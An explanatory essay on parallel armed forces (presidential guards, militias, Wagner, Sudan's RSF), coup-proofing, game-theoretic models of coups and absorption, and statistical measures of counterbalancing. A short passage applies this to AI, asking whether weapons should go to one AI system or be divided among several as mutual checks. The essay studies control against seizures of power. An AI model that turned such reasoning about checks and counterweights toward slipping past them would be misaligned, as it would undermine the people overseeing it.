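# Parallel armed forces that turn on the regime or on each other, and what they imply for dividing force among AI systems

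## What a parallel armed force is and why rulers create one

A parallel force is an armed force that a state maintains or sponsors outside the command of its regular army. Presidential guards, party militias and some kinds of armed police are examples. Many rulers keep one so that if army officers try to seize power, troops with a different chain of command can oppose them. But sometimes the parallel force itself becomes a threat. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a private military company paid by the Russian state, sent columns towards Moscow. Two months earlier, Sudan's army had gone to war with the Rapid Support Forces, a second army that Sudan's rulers had built up.

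### Coups, counterbalancing and counterweights

Political scientists use "coup" more narrowly than newspapers do. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the sitting ruler. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne still use this definition to update their list of coups, to which they provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

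Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes many events that look like one. Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over poor food rations were mutineers, because they never challenged the prime minister. Argentina's military forced out President Frondizi's cabinet in 1959, but this does not count because Frondizi stayed in office. Idi Amin's removal from Uganda in 1979 does not count because a foreign army, Tanzania's, drove him out. The 1953 overthrow in Iran does count, because Iranians carried it out, although the CIA helped. Powell and Thyne also exclude plots that never came into the open, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. Parallel forces are hard to classify under this definition. A commander who marches on the capital to have a defence minister dismissed, while professing loyalty to the president, may be closer to a mutineer than to a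 coup plotter, and it is debatable whether a militia that the state only sponsors is part of "the state".

Coup-proofing is everything a ruler does to make a coup less likely, or less likely to succeed. Counterbalancing is a form of coup-proofing that uses armed forces outside the army's command as a check on the army. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who has written a book on the practice, says in a 2020 Hamilton College interview, *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, that two features of these forces matter most. They report to the regime separately from the army, through an interior ministry or directly to the ruler, and they have access to the places that plotters would need to seize.

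A counterweight is a parallel force placed and equipped so that it could resist a coup by the army. Many parallel forces are not counterweights. Border guards under an interior ministry, for example, will not stop a coup if they are stationed several hundred kilometres from the capital. To tell potential counterweights from other parallel forces, De Bruin (2021), in *Mapping coercive institutions*, recorded the command, staffing, equipment and deployment of 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010.

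*Coup-Proofing* (1999), by the RAND analyst James Quinlivan, gives the fullest account of what such a force needs. The force must be large enough, loyal enough and close enough to engage disloyal units around the few places where a coup succeeds or fails, but it need not be as large as the army or able to win a civil war. It should report to the ruler through a channel outside the defence ministry. Its weapons should match the army's, so that plotters have to take it into account, and its soldiers must believe they can fight regular units. It is almost always a ground force, because its job is to stop troops from moving on the centres of government. Rulers restrain air forces in other ways. The Saudis, for instance, have limited their aircraft's range by restricting fuel for training flights.

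### Types of parallel force

Presidential guards are small elite units that protect the ruler, usually from barracks at or beside the residence. They can decide a coup attempt in its first hours. When rebel troops attacked Ngo Dinh Diem's palace in Saigon in November 1960, the guard held them off until loyal divisions reached the city. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had a large militia but no such guard, and in August 1975 soldiers broke into his house and killed him.

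Militarised police live in barracks, carry military weapons and answer to an interior ministry. The sociologist Morris Janowitz thought in the 1970s that such police might counterbalance armies. Quinlivan replies that they have not done so where the army has heavy weapons.

Militias recruit civilians, often through a party or a tribe. Even a large militia can be of little use in battle. Iraq's Popular Army, the militia of the ruling Baath Party, grew to perhaps 650,000 during the war with Iran in the 1980s. But it was poorly trained and had few supporting weapons, and its units often collapsed when the Iranians attacked.

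Intelligence services may also have troops. *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression* (Mehrl and Choulis, 2023) defines secret police as an internal security agency that uses violent policing and intelligence operations against political opponents. Secret police mostly watch and arrest people, which may uncover a plot but will not stop a tank column. In Iraq, the larger agencies also had uniformed units with heavier weapons and their own transport.

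The last type is the state-sponsored private company, a business that recruits and pays fighters on a government's behalf. Wagner is the best-known case. Its commander, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was a businessman, not an officer, so the state controlled the company largely through money, supplies and a personal understanding with the president.

### Reasons for creating one

Scholars have studied protection from coups more than any other reason for creating a parallel force, but some of the most dangerous of these forces began with another purpose.

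One such purpose is counterinsurgency. A government facing a rural rebellion can arm local men who know the area for less than it costs to send regular brigades, and it can disown them. Ahram (2016), in *Pro-Government Militias and the Repertoires of Illicit State Violence*, describes how Sudan's defence minister blamed attacks in Darfur on "gangs of armed bandits" whom the state could not stop, even as the government's complicity with the militias became increasingly apparent. Deniability is even more useful abroad, where an open deployment can bring sanctions or retaliation. For years Russian officials denied any connection with Wagner while its men fought in Syria and several African countries.

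A ruler's purpose in creating the force affects how safe it is for the ruler. A ruler who wants protection from a coup will screen recruits for loyalty and keep them near the palace under a trusted relative. One who wants to crush a rebellion or fight a distant war needs experienced fighters and a commander free to act independently, and may let that commander live off gold mines or looting to save the treasury money. Such a force can acquire its own income and following before anyone considers whether it could threaten the capital.

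A parallel force's purpose can also change. The Rapid Support Forces grew out of the Darfur militias, and Sudan's president later brought them to Khartoum as protection against the army. Iraq's Republican Guard changed in the opposite direction, from guarding the capital to leading invasions.

### A full system: Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

Arab states had fifty-five attempted coups between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of the attempts succeeded. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. But Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still in office when Quinlivan wrote in 1999. Quinlivan set out to explain why they had lasted, and included Saudi Arabia as a third case.

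He found five elements in all three countries. The ruler fills the critical posts through family, ethnic or religious ties, creates a parallel military, sets up several security agencies that watch the army and one another, trains the regular army well in technical skills, and funds all of this.

The people a ruler trusts are too few to both police a country and defend its borders. Syria's Alawites, the religious minority to which Asad belonged, made up 120 of every 1,000 people, and men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of Syrians. If every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, they would supply about 13.7 men for every 1,000 inhabitants (120 × 0.114). The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000, while an internal conflict like the one in Northern Ireland might require 20. So a minority of that size could just about police the country, but would have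 no men left to defend the borders. Saddam's own tribe was only 0.1 percent of Iraqis. To supply 10,000 soldiers, roughly the lower ranks of one division, a community needs more than 70,000 members even if every young man enlists. A ruler who wants a large army therefore has to arm people the regime does not trust. A parallel military makes that tolerable by keeping trusted troops in the capital and sending the others to face the enemy.

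Quinlivan took the main ground forces of the three countries from figures for 1998:

| Country | Regular army | Parallel military |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3 armoured, 5 mechanised and 1 airborne brigades | National Guard: 3 mechanised and 5 infantry brigades |
| Iraq | 3 armoured, 3 mechanised and 12 infantry divisions | Republican Guard: 2 armoured, 3 mechanised and 1 infantry divisions; Special Republican Guard: 4 brigades; Special Forces: 2 brigades |
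| Syria | 6 armoured and 3 mechanised divisions | Republican Guard: 1 division; Special Forces: 1 division |

The five elements include training the regular army, which makes officers more capable but, Quinlivan argues, also makes a coup harder to hide. Skilled officers know how much force an operation takes. They will plan to defeat the parallel military rather than hope it stays in barracks, so they will want several times its strength. To get it, they must bring more units into the plot, and every additional conversation is a chance for the security agencies to hear of it. The ruler also needs more than one security agency. Iraq had a single security chief, Nazim Kzar, until he attempted a coup in June 1973 and almost succeeded. Its security agencies have multiplied since then.

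Saudi Arabia's system goes back to a revolt by an irregular force. The Ikhwan, religious fighters who had helped Ibn Saud conquer Arabia, wanted to keep raiding rival tribes across a border that Britain now protected. When Ibn Saud tried to bring them under control in 1929, they rebelled, and he defeated them with loyal tribes, townsmen and regular troops. The loyal tribes later supplied men for the National Guard. In the 1970s, Saudi planners posted the regular army to new military cities on the edges of the country and the larger Guard units to Riyadh, Jeddah and Ha'il, so that the Guard stood between the army and the capital.

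Iraq's Republican Guard outgrew its original role as a counterweight to the regular army. It was a single reinforced brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980 and had some seven brigades by 1986. It expanded to twenty-eight after a meeting in March 1987 at which Saddam and his commanders reportedly faced the possibility of defeat. Saddam's home town of Tikrit could not supply so many men, so the Guard began to take competent soldiers and college students from all over the country. It became Iraq's best offensive force, and the army's chief of staff later said that it had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. By then the Guard was also so large and recruited so widely that it needed watching. After the Gulf War Saddam formed the Special Republican Guard, whose duties included protecting the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

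Syria came closer to disaster. Asad had put his brother Rifaat in charge of the first of the parallel militaries, the Defense Companies, which by 1982 had four brigades and priority for new tanks. After Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him. On the night of 26 February 1984, the Special Forces and the Republican Guard deployed in Damascus against Rifaat's men, supported by part of an armoured division. The standoff lasted more than a month. Religious leaders of one Alawite community reportedly ordered their followers to leave the Defense Companies. On 30 March Rifaat moved his troops into the city in force, but he accepted his brother's authority when the two met face to face. Asad sent him abroad, cut the Companies down to an ordinary army division and reduced the soldiers' pay to match. Folding a parallel force into the regular army's chain of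 command in this way is called absorption. Quinlivan reads the episode as proof that parallel militaries can block a sudden seizure of power. That is fair, but the threat also came from a parallel military, and it was held in check mainly by two others.

The system considerably weakens a country's army in war. Shortly before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet T-62 tanks. The Egyptians put theirs in the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal. The Syrians gave theirs to the Republican Guard and to two divisions in reserve, so the divisions that made the surprise first assault fought in older tanks.

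Neither Iraq's regime nor Syria's ever fell to a coup. An American-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out Asad's son in December 2024. But the survival of three regimes doesn't prove that parallel forces were the reason they survived. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, makes this objection to many earlier studies, which looked mainly at rulers who had counterbalanced and stayed in power.

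### Three ways in which it goes wrong

A parallel force may attack the ruler. In July 2023, Niger's presidential guard overthrew the president it was supposed to protect. The next day the chief of staff of Liberia's armed forces, Prince C. Johnson III, urged West African governments to limit the power of such guards, according to Africa Defense Forum's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023). The Ikhwan also revolted against the ruler they had served.

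A parallel force may instead fight the army, as in Sudan. This can happen even when the parallel force is loyal to the ruler. If army officers attempt a coup and the parallel force defends the ruler as intended, the two will fight each other in the capital. De Bruin finds that coup attempts are more likely to grow into civil war where a state has several security forces.

The army may also rebel because the parallel force exists. Kwame Nkrumah, the first leader of independent Ghana, bought Soviet arms and set up a Soviet-trained presidential guard. This angered British-trained officers with long ties to Britain, according to RANE's *The Devious Art of Securing Influence in Africa* (2016), and the army overthrew him in 1966. The guard was only one of several grievances, and such a force does not always provoke the army. Emily VanMeter summarises De Bruin's comparison of Ghana with three other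 countries in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. Mali created a popular militia and its ruler also fell, while Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and their rulers survived. Timing may matter as much as the type of force. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) treats military retaliation as a significant risk for any dictator who splits up the armed forces, and builds on earlier findings that coup-proofing works only at the right moment.

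A remedy for one of these dangers can be useless against another. Choosing guards more carefully makes them less likely to attack the ruler, but it does nothing to calm an army that resents the guards' pay and weapons.

Parallel forces are relevant to AI because coups have so far needed soldiers willing to take part, or at least to stand aside. If machines replace those soldiers, someone must decide whether to give the weapons to one AI system or to several, each with its own developer and chain of command. Some writers on AI propose dividing the weapons among several systems, which would be counterbalancing with machines in place of guards and militias.

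## Theory: why a second force hinders coups and how it becomes a threat

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) compares two ways a counterweight can stop a coup. It can create a coordination problem for plotters, because officers in separate forces have trouble plotting together. It can also create a commitment problem, because the counterweight's soldiers expect new rulers to disband them and cannot trust a promise not to, which gives them reason to resist. If the government decides to merge these soldiers into the army, the same fear of losing their force may lead them to fight the government.

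### Coordination and commitment

Coup plotters need to know who will join them. Generals in a unified army meet often without attracting attention, and plotters who can settle everything in advance may not need to move any troops. The commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so plotters may have to announce the coup in public and hope that the other force declares its support, as VanMeter explains in The Strategy Bridge.

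Economists model this kind of uncertainty with "global games", in which each potential participant has different, imperfect information about the regime's strength and must guess what the others will do. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) fits such a model of coups to data from many countries. It separates the effects of what participants gain from a successful coup, how strong the regime is, and how good their information is. A counterweight could affect all three. It adds troops to the regime's side and makes it harder for officers to learn one another's intentions, but if the army hates it, it also makes a successful coup more attractive. So a ruler who creates one may face attempts that are less likely to succeed but no less frequent.

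The commitment problem arises when plotters try to buy off the counterweight. Suppose an army general promises the commander of the presidential guard that the guard will keep its pay, weapons and privileges if it stays in barracks during the coup. Once the coup succeeds, the new government will have a strong reason to break up the guard, because the deposed ruler might use it to return to power, and by then the guard will have lost its chance to resist. So even if the general is sincere, the guard does better to fight while the outcome is still open.

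De Bruin concluded from statistics and sixteen case studies that counterweights work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) instead describe counterbalancing as a way to make coordination harder, and argue that the best protection depends on who is plotting, because senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different opportunities. If coordination is the main obstacle, a ruler need only keep the forces apart and watch them, but if resistance matters more, the counterweight also needs weapons, good positions and a stake in the ruler's survival.

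Some of what hinders coup plotters also weakens the army in war, as in Syria in 1973. Jonathan Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, notes that counterbalancing takes resources from the regular army and makes it harder for units to coordinate.

### Why the army may try anyway

A counterweight can make a coup less likely to succeed without deterring it. In an invented example, the army values a successful coup at 10 and a failed one at −5. Without a counterweight, the chance of success is 0.6, so the expected value of an attempt is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = +4. A counterweight cuts the chance of success to 0.3 and the expected value to 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5. The army will now stay in barracks if it loses nothing by doing so.

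But the army probably does lose something, because the new force competes with it for money, recruits and standing. Suppose the army loses 1 from the rival's mere existence. Doing nothing is now worth −1 and a coup is worth −0.5, so the army still prefers to attempt a coup, even though the rival has halved its chance of success.

In this example, the counterweight would deter the army only if it cut a coup's chance of success below 4/15, or about 0.27. That threshold depends on the assumption that the army loses 5 in all if a coup fails. If the army had to go on living with its rival after a failure, the loss would be 6 and an attempt would be worth −1.2, so the army would not attempt a coup.

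The army may resent a counterweight from the day the ruler announces it, but the force takes months to recruit and arm. Suppose success is worth only 3 to the army. Without a counterweight, a coup attempt is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, so the army leaves the ruler alone. When the ruler starts to build the new force, the army expects to lose 1 by doing nothing, while its chance of success is still 0.6. It now prefers an attempt, which has an expected loss of only 0.2. If the ruler gets through this period and the chance of success drops to 0.3, an attempt will be worth −2.6 and the army will prefer to do nothing. This would fit De Bruin's finding that attempts are more likely in the year after a ruler creates a counterweight, though the reason may instead be that rulers create counterweights when they already expect a coup.

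A ruler's precautions can also lead to civil war instead of a coup. The political scientist Philip Roessler, whose work on sub-Saharan Africa McMahon and Slantchev discuss in the article described below, argues that rulers who suspect their allies try to shut them out of the armed forces, which frightens the allies and makes them readier to use violence. The allies attempt a coup if the ruler fails to exclude them, but otherwise they have to rebel from outside, which leads to civil war.

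### The guardianship dilemma

In these examples the army has nobody to fight but the ruler's supporters. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) adds an outside enemy. The old dilemma in the title is that a guard strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. McMahon and Slantchev argue that the risk of a coup need not be greatest when a dangerous enemy forces the ruler to build a strong army, because the enemy also makes seizing power less attractive. Officers who take over have to deal with the enemy themselves. After soldiers overthrew Mali's president, Amadou Toumani Touré, in March 2012, they still faced the Tuareg rebellion.

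Their model has two players, a ruler and a general. It runs as follows:

1. The ruler picks a general from some social group, chooses how competent the general will be, and hands over military resources. Members of the group get a benefit *b* from the existing order.
2. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup. A coup costs the general *c* whether or not it succeeds.
3. An outside threat of size *T*, foreign or domestic, then arrives, and whoever is left in charge of the army has to meet it.

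A side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the total strength. The general's strength is competence multiplied by resources, and the ruler's guards have a strength of 1. A general with a strength of 4 therefore beats the guards with probability 4/5. A general who takes power and defeats the outside threat gets a payoff of 1, a loyal general who defeats it gets *b*, and a general who loses either fight gets nothing.

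McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with *b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.30 and threats of 1 and 4. For a general with a strength of 4, those values give the following results:

| Outside threat | Chance of defeating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.10 |

The general attempts a coup under the smaller threat and stays loyal under the larger one. A larger threat makes both choices worse, especially the coup, because the general bears the full burden of a coup for a prize that the enemy may soon take away. With these numbers, the general switches to loyalty once the threat reaches about 3.3.

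In the model, no coup happens if the ruler knows the size of the threat. The ruler keeps the general's resources just low enough to make loyalty the better choice, even if that leaves the army too weak for the enemy. Coups happen because the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably small provides few resources, and is safe from a coup but badly exposed to the enemy if the guess is wrong. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably large provides more. If it then turns out to be small, the general has a strong army and little to fear from taking over.

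The ruler cannot simply ask the general how serious a threat is. McMahon and Slantchev explain in *Appendix C* to the article that officers have a motive to misrepresent the threat if the truth would lead the ruler to restrict them, so the ruler will doubt even an honest report. They add that a general who was loyal because of an enemy may stop being loyal once that enemy is defeated. The ruler can then dismiss the general or deprive the army of resources, both of which may be difficult, or make sure that there is always another enemy. The same reasoning applies to a parallel force that a ruler has raised for a particular war.

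In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler always appoints the most competent general available and controls the general through resources, because the ruler has to pay for resources but not for competence. *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies* (Bausch 2018) reaches the opposite result with a different model, in which leaders who could face a coup choose less able but more loyal commanders. In a second model, they also rotate commanders so that none becomes too strong.

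The main limitation of McMahon and Slantchev's model for studying parallel forces is that only the ruler and the general make choices. The model treats the armed forces as one actor and represents the ruler's guards as a number, assuming that they always fight for the ruler at full strength. McMahon and Slantchev defend this simplification as a way to isolate the basic dilemma, and argue that the results hold for any fixed level of protection. They are probably right, but the model cannot explain why a counterweight would be loyal.

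### Guards who stand aside

Soldiers can bring down a ruler without seizing power, by staying in barracks while a crowd or a rebel army overthrows the regime. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) models this option along with the ruler's choice between a competent army and a "personalist" one, chosen for its ties to the ruler. Because a competent army often survives a change of regime intact, Paine argues, rulers have more to fear from its indifference than from its ability to carry out a coup.

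Paine, in *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”*, gives the exact condition under which a competent army prefers fighting for the ruler to standing aside. Let *p* be the army's chance of defeating the ruler's opponents. Let *t* be what the army can expect if those opponents take over without a fight, and let *g* be the fraction of *t* that it still gets if it fights them and loses. The army will fight only if the ruler's survival is worth at least

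*t* × [(1 − *g*)/*p* + *g*].

Suppose that the army has an even chance of winning, expects 0.4 under the new rulers, and would keep half of that after a defeat. It will then fight for the ruler only if his survival is worth at least 0.4 × (0.5/0.5 + 0.5) = 0.6 to it. An army that expects nothing from the new rulers (*t* = 0) always prefers fighting to standing aside. This is why Paine concludes that only radical movements that threaten the entire elite can make a competent army loyal.

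An army's prospects under the ruler's opponents also affect which kind of disloyalty it prefers. It stands aside if it would do well under them, but would rather take power itself if it would do badly. Paine's personalist army can expect nothing after the ruler's fall, so it never stands aside, though it may still attempt a coup.

Paine, like McMahon and Slantchev, treats the military as one actor, so the ruler has either a competent army or a personalist one, never both. The reasoning still applies to a counterweight. A guard that expects plotters to disband it is in the position of the army with *t* = 0 and will fight, while one whose officers expect good careers under the new government may do nothing. Treating the guard better helps the ruler only if the plotters cannot credibly offer the same. Plotters may also find it easier to win over a guard of skilled professionals, who are useful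 to any government, than one the public hates.

A counterweight can also be less necessary when the army can make credible promises. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) argues that the commanders of a professional army can credibly promise to support a dictator who shares power with the officer corps, and credibly threaten to remove one who does not. A dictator with such an army does best to share power, but one whose officers cannot guarantee what their troops will do has more reason to seek protection outside the army.

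### Why absorption can start a war

Disputes over absorption preceded both Wagner's march on Moscow and the war in Sudan. Neither McMahon and Slantchev's model nor Paine's can represent such a dispute, because neither has an army and a parallel force as separate players. The closest models describe bargaining between two armed sides, usually states.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides fight when some peaceful settlement would usually leave both better off, since war destroys lives and wealth. One of Fearon's answers is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement. If one side is about to become much stronger, it will later be able to demand more, and it cannot bind itself not to. The weakening side may then attack at once because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept". This can happen even when both sides understand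 each other perfectly and would like to avoid the destruction of war.

Absorption deliberately shifts power in this way. Suppose an army and a parallel force are dividing money, posts and influence worth 1 in total. If they fight now, the parallel force wins everything with probability 0.45, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The expected value of war is therefore 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 for the parallel force and 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 for the army. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 0.40 for the parallel force and 0.60 for the army.

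After absorption, however, the army will control the parallel force's weapons, pay and promotions, and the parallel force will be able to enforce a share of only 0.10. The army can promise 0.40 today, but once the merger is complete it can take 0.90 for itself. The parallel force foresees this, so it fights now for 0.35 rather than accept absorption and end up with 0.10.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition for such a breakdown. Let *M*₁ be what the rising side can secure for itself by force and *M*₂ what the declining side can secure. *B* is the value of everything there is to divide, and δ is the weight that both sides place on the next period compared with the present one. Bargaining fails if

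δ*M*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)].

The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is what the two forces save by not fighting. In the example, with δ set at 1, absorbing the parallel force raises what the army can secure from 0.45 to 0.90, a shift of 0.45. Not fighting saves only 1 − (0.45 + 0.35) = 0.20. The parallel force would accept absorption only if it could still enforce a share of at least 0.35 afterwards.

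The advantage of surprise can make peace harder to keep when two forces share a capital. Suppose the parallel force would win with probability 0.60 if it struck first and 0.30 if the army did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.10 of what they are dividing by fighting. The parallel force would then want a share of at least 0.50 to keep the peace and the army at least 0.60, so no split could satisfy both. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes war on its own, since rivals may live with the same weapons for years without attacking, but it leaves fewer agreements that both sides would keep. A deadline for absorbing the parallel force into the army would add a reason to act soon.

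Armies face a similar problem when a country becomes democratic. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, by Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, models a new democratic government that inherits a powerful military. Soldiers expect the government to reform the armed forces as soon as it can, so they don't believe its promises of future rewards. The government must then make costly concessions or face a high risk of a coup. McMahon and Slantchev object that no government can disband an army overnight, and that it has good reason to keep paying soldiers as long as they could still carry out a coup. This objection is fair for slow reforms but weaker where a government can take over a unit's ammunition, fuel and payroll within days.

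A parallel force may also fight when most of its members would do better to accept absorption. Powell models two domestic factions that compete for control of one country while that country bargains with another. The faction in power decides whether to go to war. If winning would greatly improve its chance of staying in power, it may choose war even though the country as a whole would gain from a settlement. A parallel force's commander can be in the same position, because absorption might give the soldiers regular pay and pensions but leave the commander with nothing.

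Fearon also develops another explanation of war, based on ignorance and bluff. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each gains by exaggerating. In 1904, for example, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Powell replies that ignorance is a poor explanation for long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side knows fairly well what the other can do. An army and a parallel force that have served the same ruler may know a good deal about each other from the start, but both can be seriously mistaken about which side other units will join. VanMeter notes that De Bruin's book leaves explanations of this kind largely undeveloped.

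Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the power-shift model doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the worked example, one side wins everything, so neither side has a later promise to break. But in real battles both forces often survive and must negotiate again, and the parallel force still has no reason to trust what the army will do after a merger.

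### What would remove the incentive to fight

An enforceable guarantee would be enough if it left the parallel force with at least 0.35 after absorption. For instance, the force might keep its units intact inside the army, or hold commands that the army could not take away. But whatever allows it to enforce the agreement also allows it to fight, so the ruler would have absorbed it only formally.

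The army could instead pay the parallel force in advance. Fearon observes that a rising side can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength, and he interprets the "compensation" that European powers once gave one another after territorial gains as a case of this. In the example, an immediate payment of 0.25 would bring the parallel force's total to 0.35 and leave the army with 0.65, well above the 0.45 it could expect from war. But the army must be unable to take the payment back later, so money in a foreign bank might work, while a gold mine inside the country would not.

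Past dealings sometimes make a promise believable without any payment. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that such dealings explain why regimes founded by rebels last so long. During a long war, the rebel leader has to delegate control to the top commanders, and this shared history makes a promise to keep sharing power after victory believable. An army and a force that the ruler built up as its rival do not share that kind of history.

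Gradual absorption is another possibility. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that itself provides military strength. They never fight as long as each concession changes the chance of victory only slightly. The losing side gives way a little at a time, and at every step it does no worse by accepting than by fighting. War can break out if a single concession, such as handing over a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in that chance. In Powell's version, in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) is needed to make war certain. If war destroys 0.2 of the prize, as in the example of the army and the parallel force, that is a jump of 0.25.

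This remedy depends on benefits arriving each period, so that the weakening side collects its share while it waits. If the two forces divide the prize only once, at the end, the parallel force will foresee that its share will be 0.10 and fight at the beginning. Absorption may also be hard to break into small steps. Soldiers can transfer a battalion at a time, but the army may gain control of the heavy weapons or the capital's garrison all at once.

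That leaves a third party to hold both sides to the agreement. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, a problem that an effective sheriff would solve. The third party must be strong enough to punish the army after the merger and must still want to do so when the parallel force has nothing left to offer. A foreign government may have lost interest by then. A ruler who has just absorbed the parallel force depends on the army for protection and is therefore poorly placed to punish it.

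## Statistics: coups and civil wars in states with parallel forces

A counterweight to the army can make a coup less likely to succeed but give the army a new reason to attempt one, so theory alone cannot show whether it makes a ruler safer. Political scientists have therefore studied data on coups and security forces in dozens of countries. The best evidence suggests that coups succeed less often where the army has armed rivals, but researchers disagree about whether soldiers attempt fewer coups in those countries. Studies have also found more civil conflict in countries with such rivals, at least where coups are a serious danger.

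### How researchers measure counterbalancing

In 2003, Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer published an early index that combines the number of a state's military organisations with the size of its paramilitary forces relative to its regular ones. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, prefers a measure that leaves out navies and air forces without ground troops, because they can do little to carry out or stop a coup.

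Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt created that measure. They count only organisations that can fight on the ground, and they take each one's size into account. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, set out the formula. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares of a country's ground personnel who serve in each organisation, the effective number of organisations is

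1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament. Some invented cases show how it behaves:

| Forces | Calculation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Army only | 1 / 1² | 1 |
| Army 80 percent, guard 20 percent | 1 / (0.64 + 0.04) | 1.47 |
| Two equal forces | 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) | 2 |
| Army 60 percent, militia 30 percent, guard 10 percent | 1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) | 2.17 |

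Before the 2012 coup, Mali's army had 7,300 men and its paramilitary forces had 4,800, according to Powell. If the paramilitaries count as one organisation, Mali's effective number was about 1.9, close to the 2 for two equal forces.

The formula does not account for where troops are stationed, what weapons they carry or whom they obey. A palace guard with 2 percent of a country's soldiers raises the effective number only from 1 to 1.04, although Quinlivan's cases suggest that a small force can stop a coup if it is close enough. A large border force far from the capital raises the number much more but may be no use against a coup. The personnel figures are also doubtful in some countries. Powell notes that Milton Obote, Uganda's president, complained that even he did not know the size and composition of the army when Idi Amin led it.

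De Bruin's State Security Forces dataset, which covers 375 forces in 110 countries, deals with part of this problem. It draws on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news reports and other sources, and De Bruin can use it to count the forces that could plausibly resist a coup separately from those that could not.

Neither dataset can show why a government created a force. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, argues that many states divide their forces so that each can specialise. India, for example, needs tanks to deter Pakistan and lighter units to fight insurgents, so Dworschak treats its many forces as a division of labour in a country with little risk of a coup. But De Bruin, in Good Authority's *Trump wants Venezuela’s military to remove its president*, cites India as a country whose early rulers invested in internal security forces to protect the regime. If specialists can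 disagree about a country as well documented as India, a count of forces will almost certainly misclassify some other countries.

Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement*, treats coup-proofing as something that cannot be observed directly and estimates it from several indicators, including security forces outside the army's command, civilians in cabinet posts, purges of officers and cuts in military spending. The estimates cover 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. They may describe a regime's precautions better than a count of forces does, but they are less useful for judging parallel forces, because a regime can score highly for other reasons, such as purging its officers.

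### Whether coups succeed

De Bruin found in 2018 that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed, and the 2020 book reaches the same conclusion with the data on 110 countries. De Bruin writes in Good Authority that the failure rate is almost twice as high where a regime has at least three security forces as where it has fewer.

A strong army could make coups easier and also frighten rulers into creating rival forces, so military strength might explain both. De Bruin checked this. According to VanMeter's review in The Strategy Bridge, military strength correlates only weakly with counterbalancing and with the success of coups, which makes it unlikely to account for the result.

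Coup success rates can also understate how much protection a counterweight gives, because they leave out coups that soldiers decided not to attempt. If a counterweight deters the weakest plotters, those who still go ahead will be stronger than average and will succeed more often. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, addresses this with a selection model that jointly estimates whether an attempt takes place and whether it succeeds.

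### Whether soldiers attempt fewer coups

Powell's 2012 article covers the whole world from 1961 to 2000 and concludes that counterbalancing deters coup attempts, but this conclusion depends on how counterbalancing is measured. According to Jin, Powell found fewer coup attempts and fewer successes in countries with paramilitary forces, but no significant relationship between the effective number of ground organisations and either outcome.

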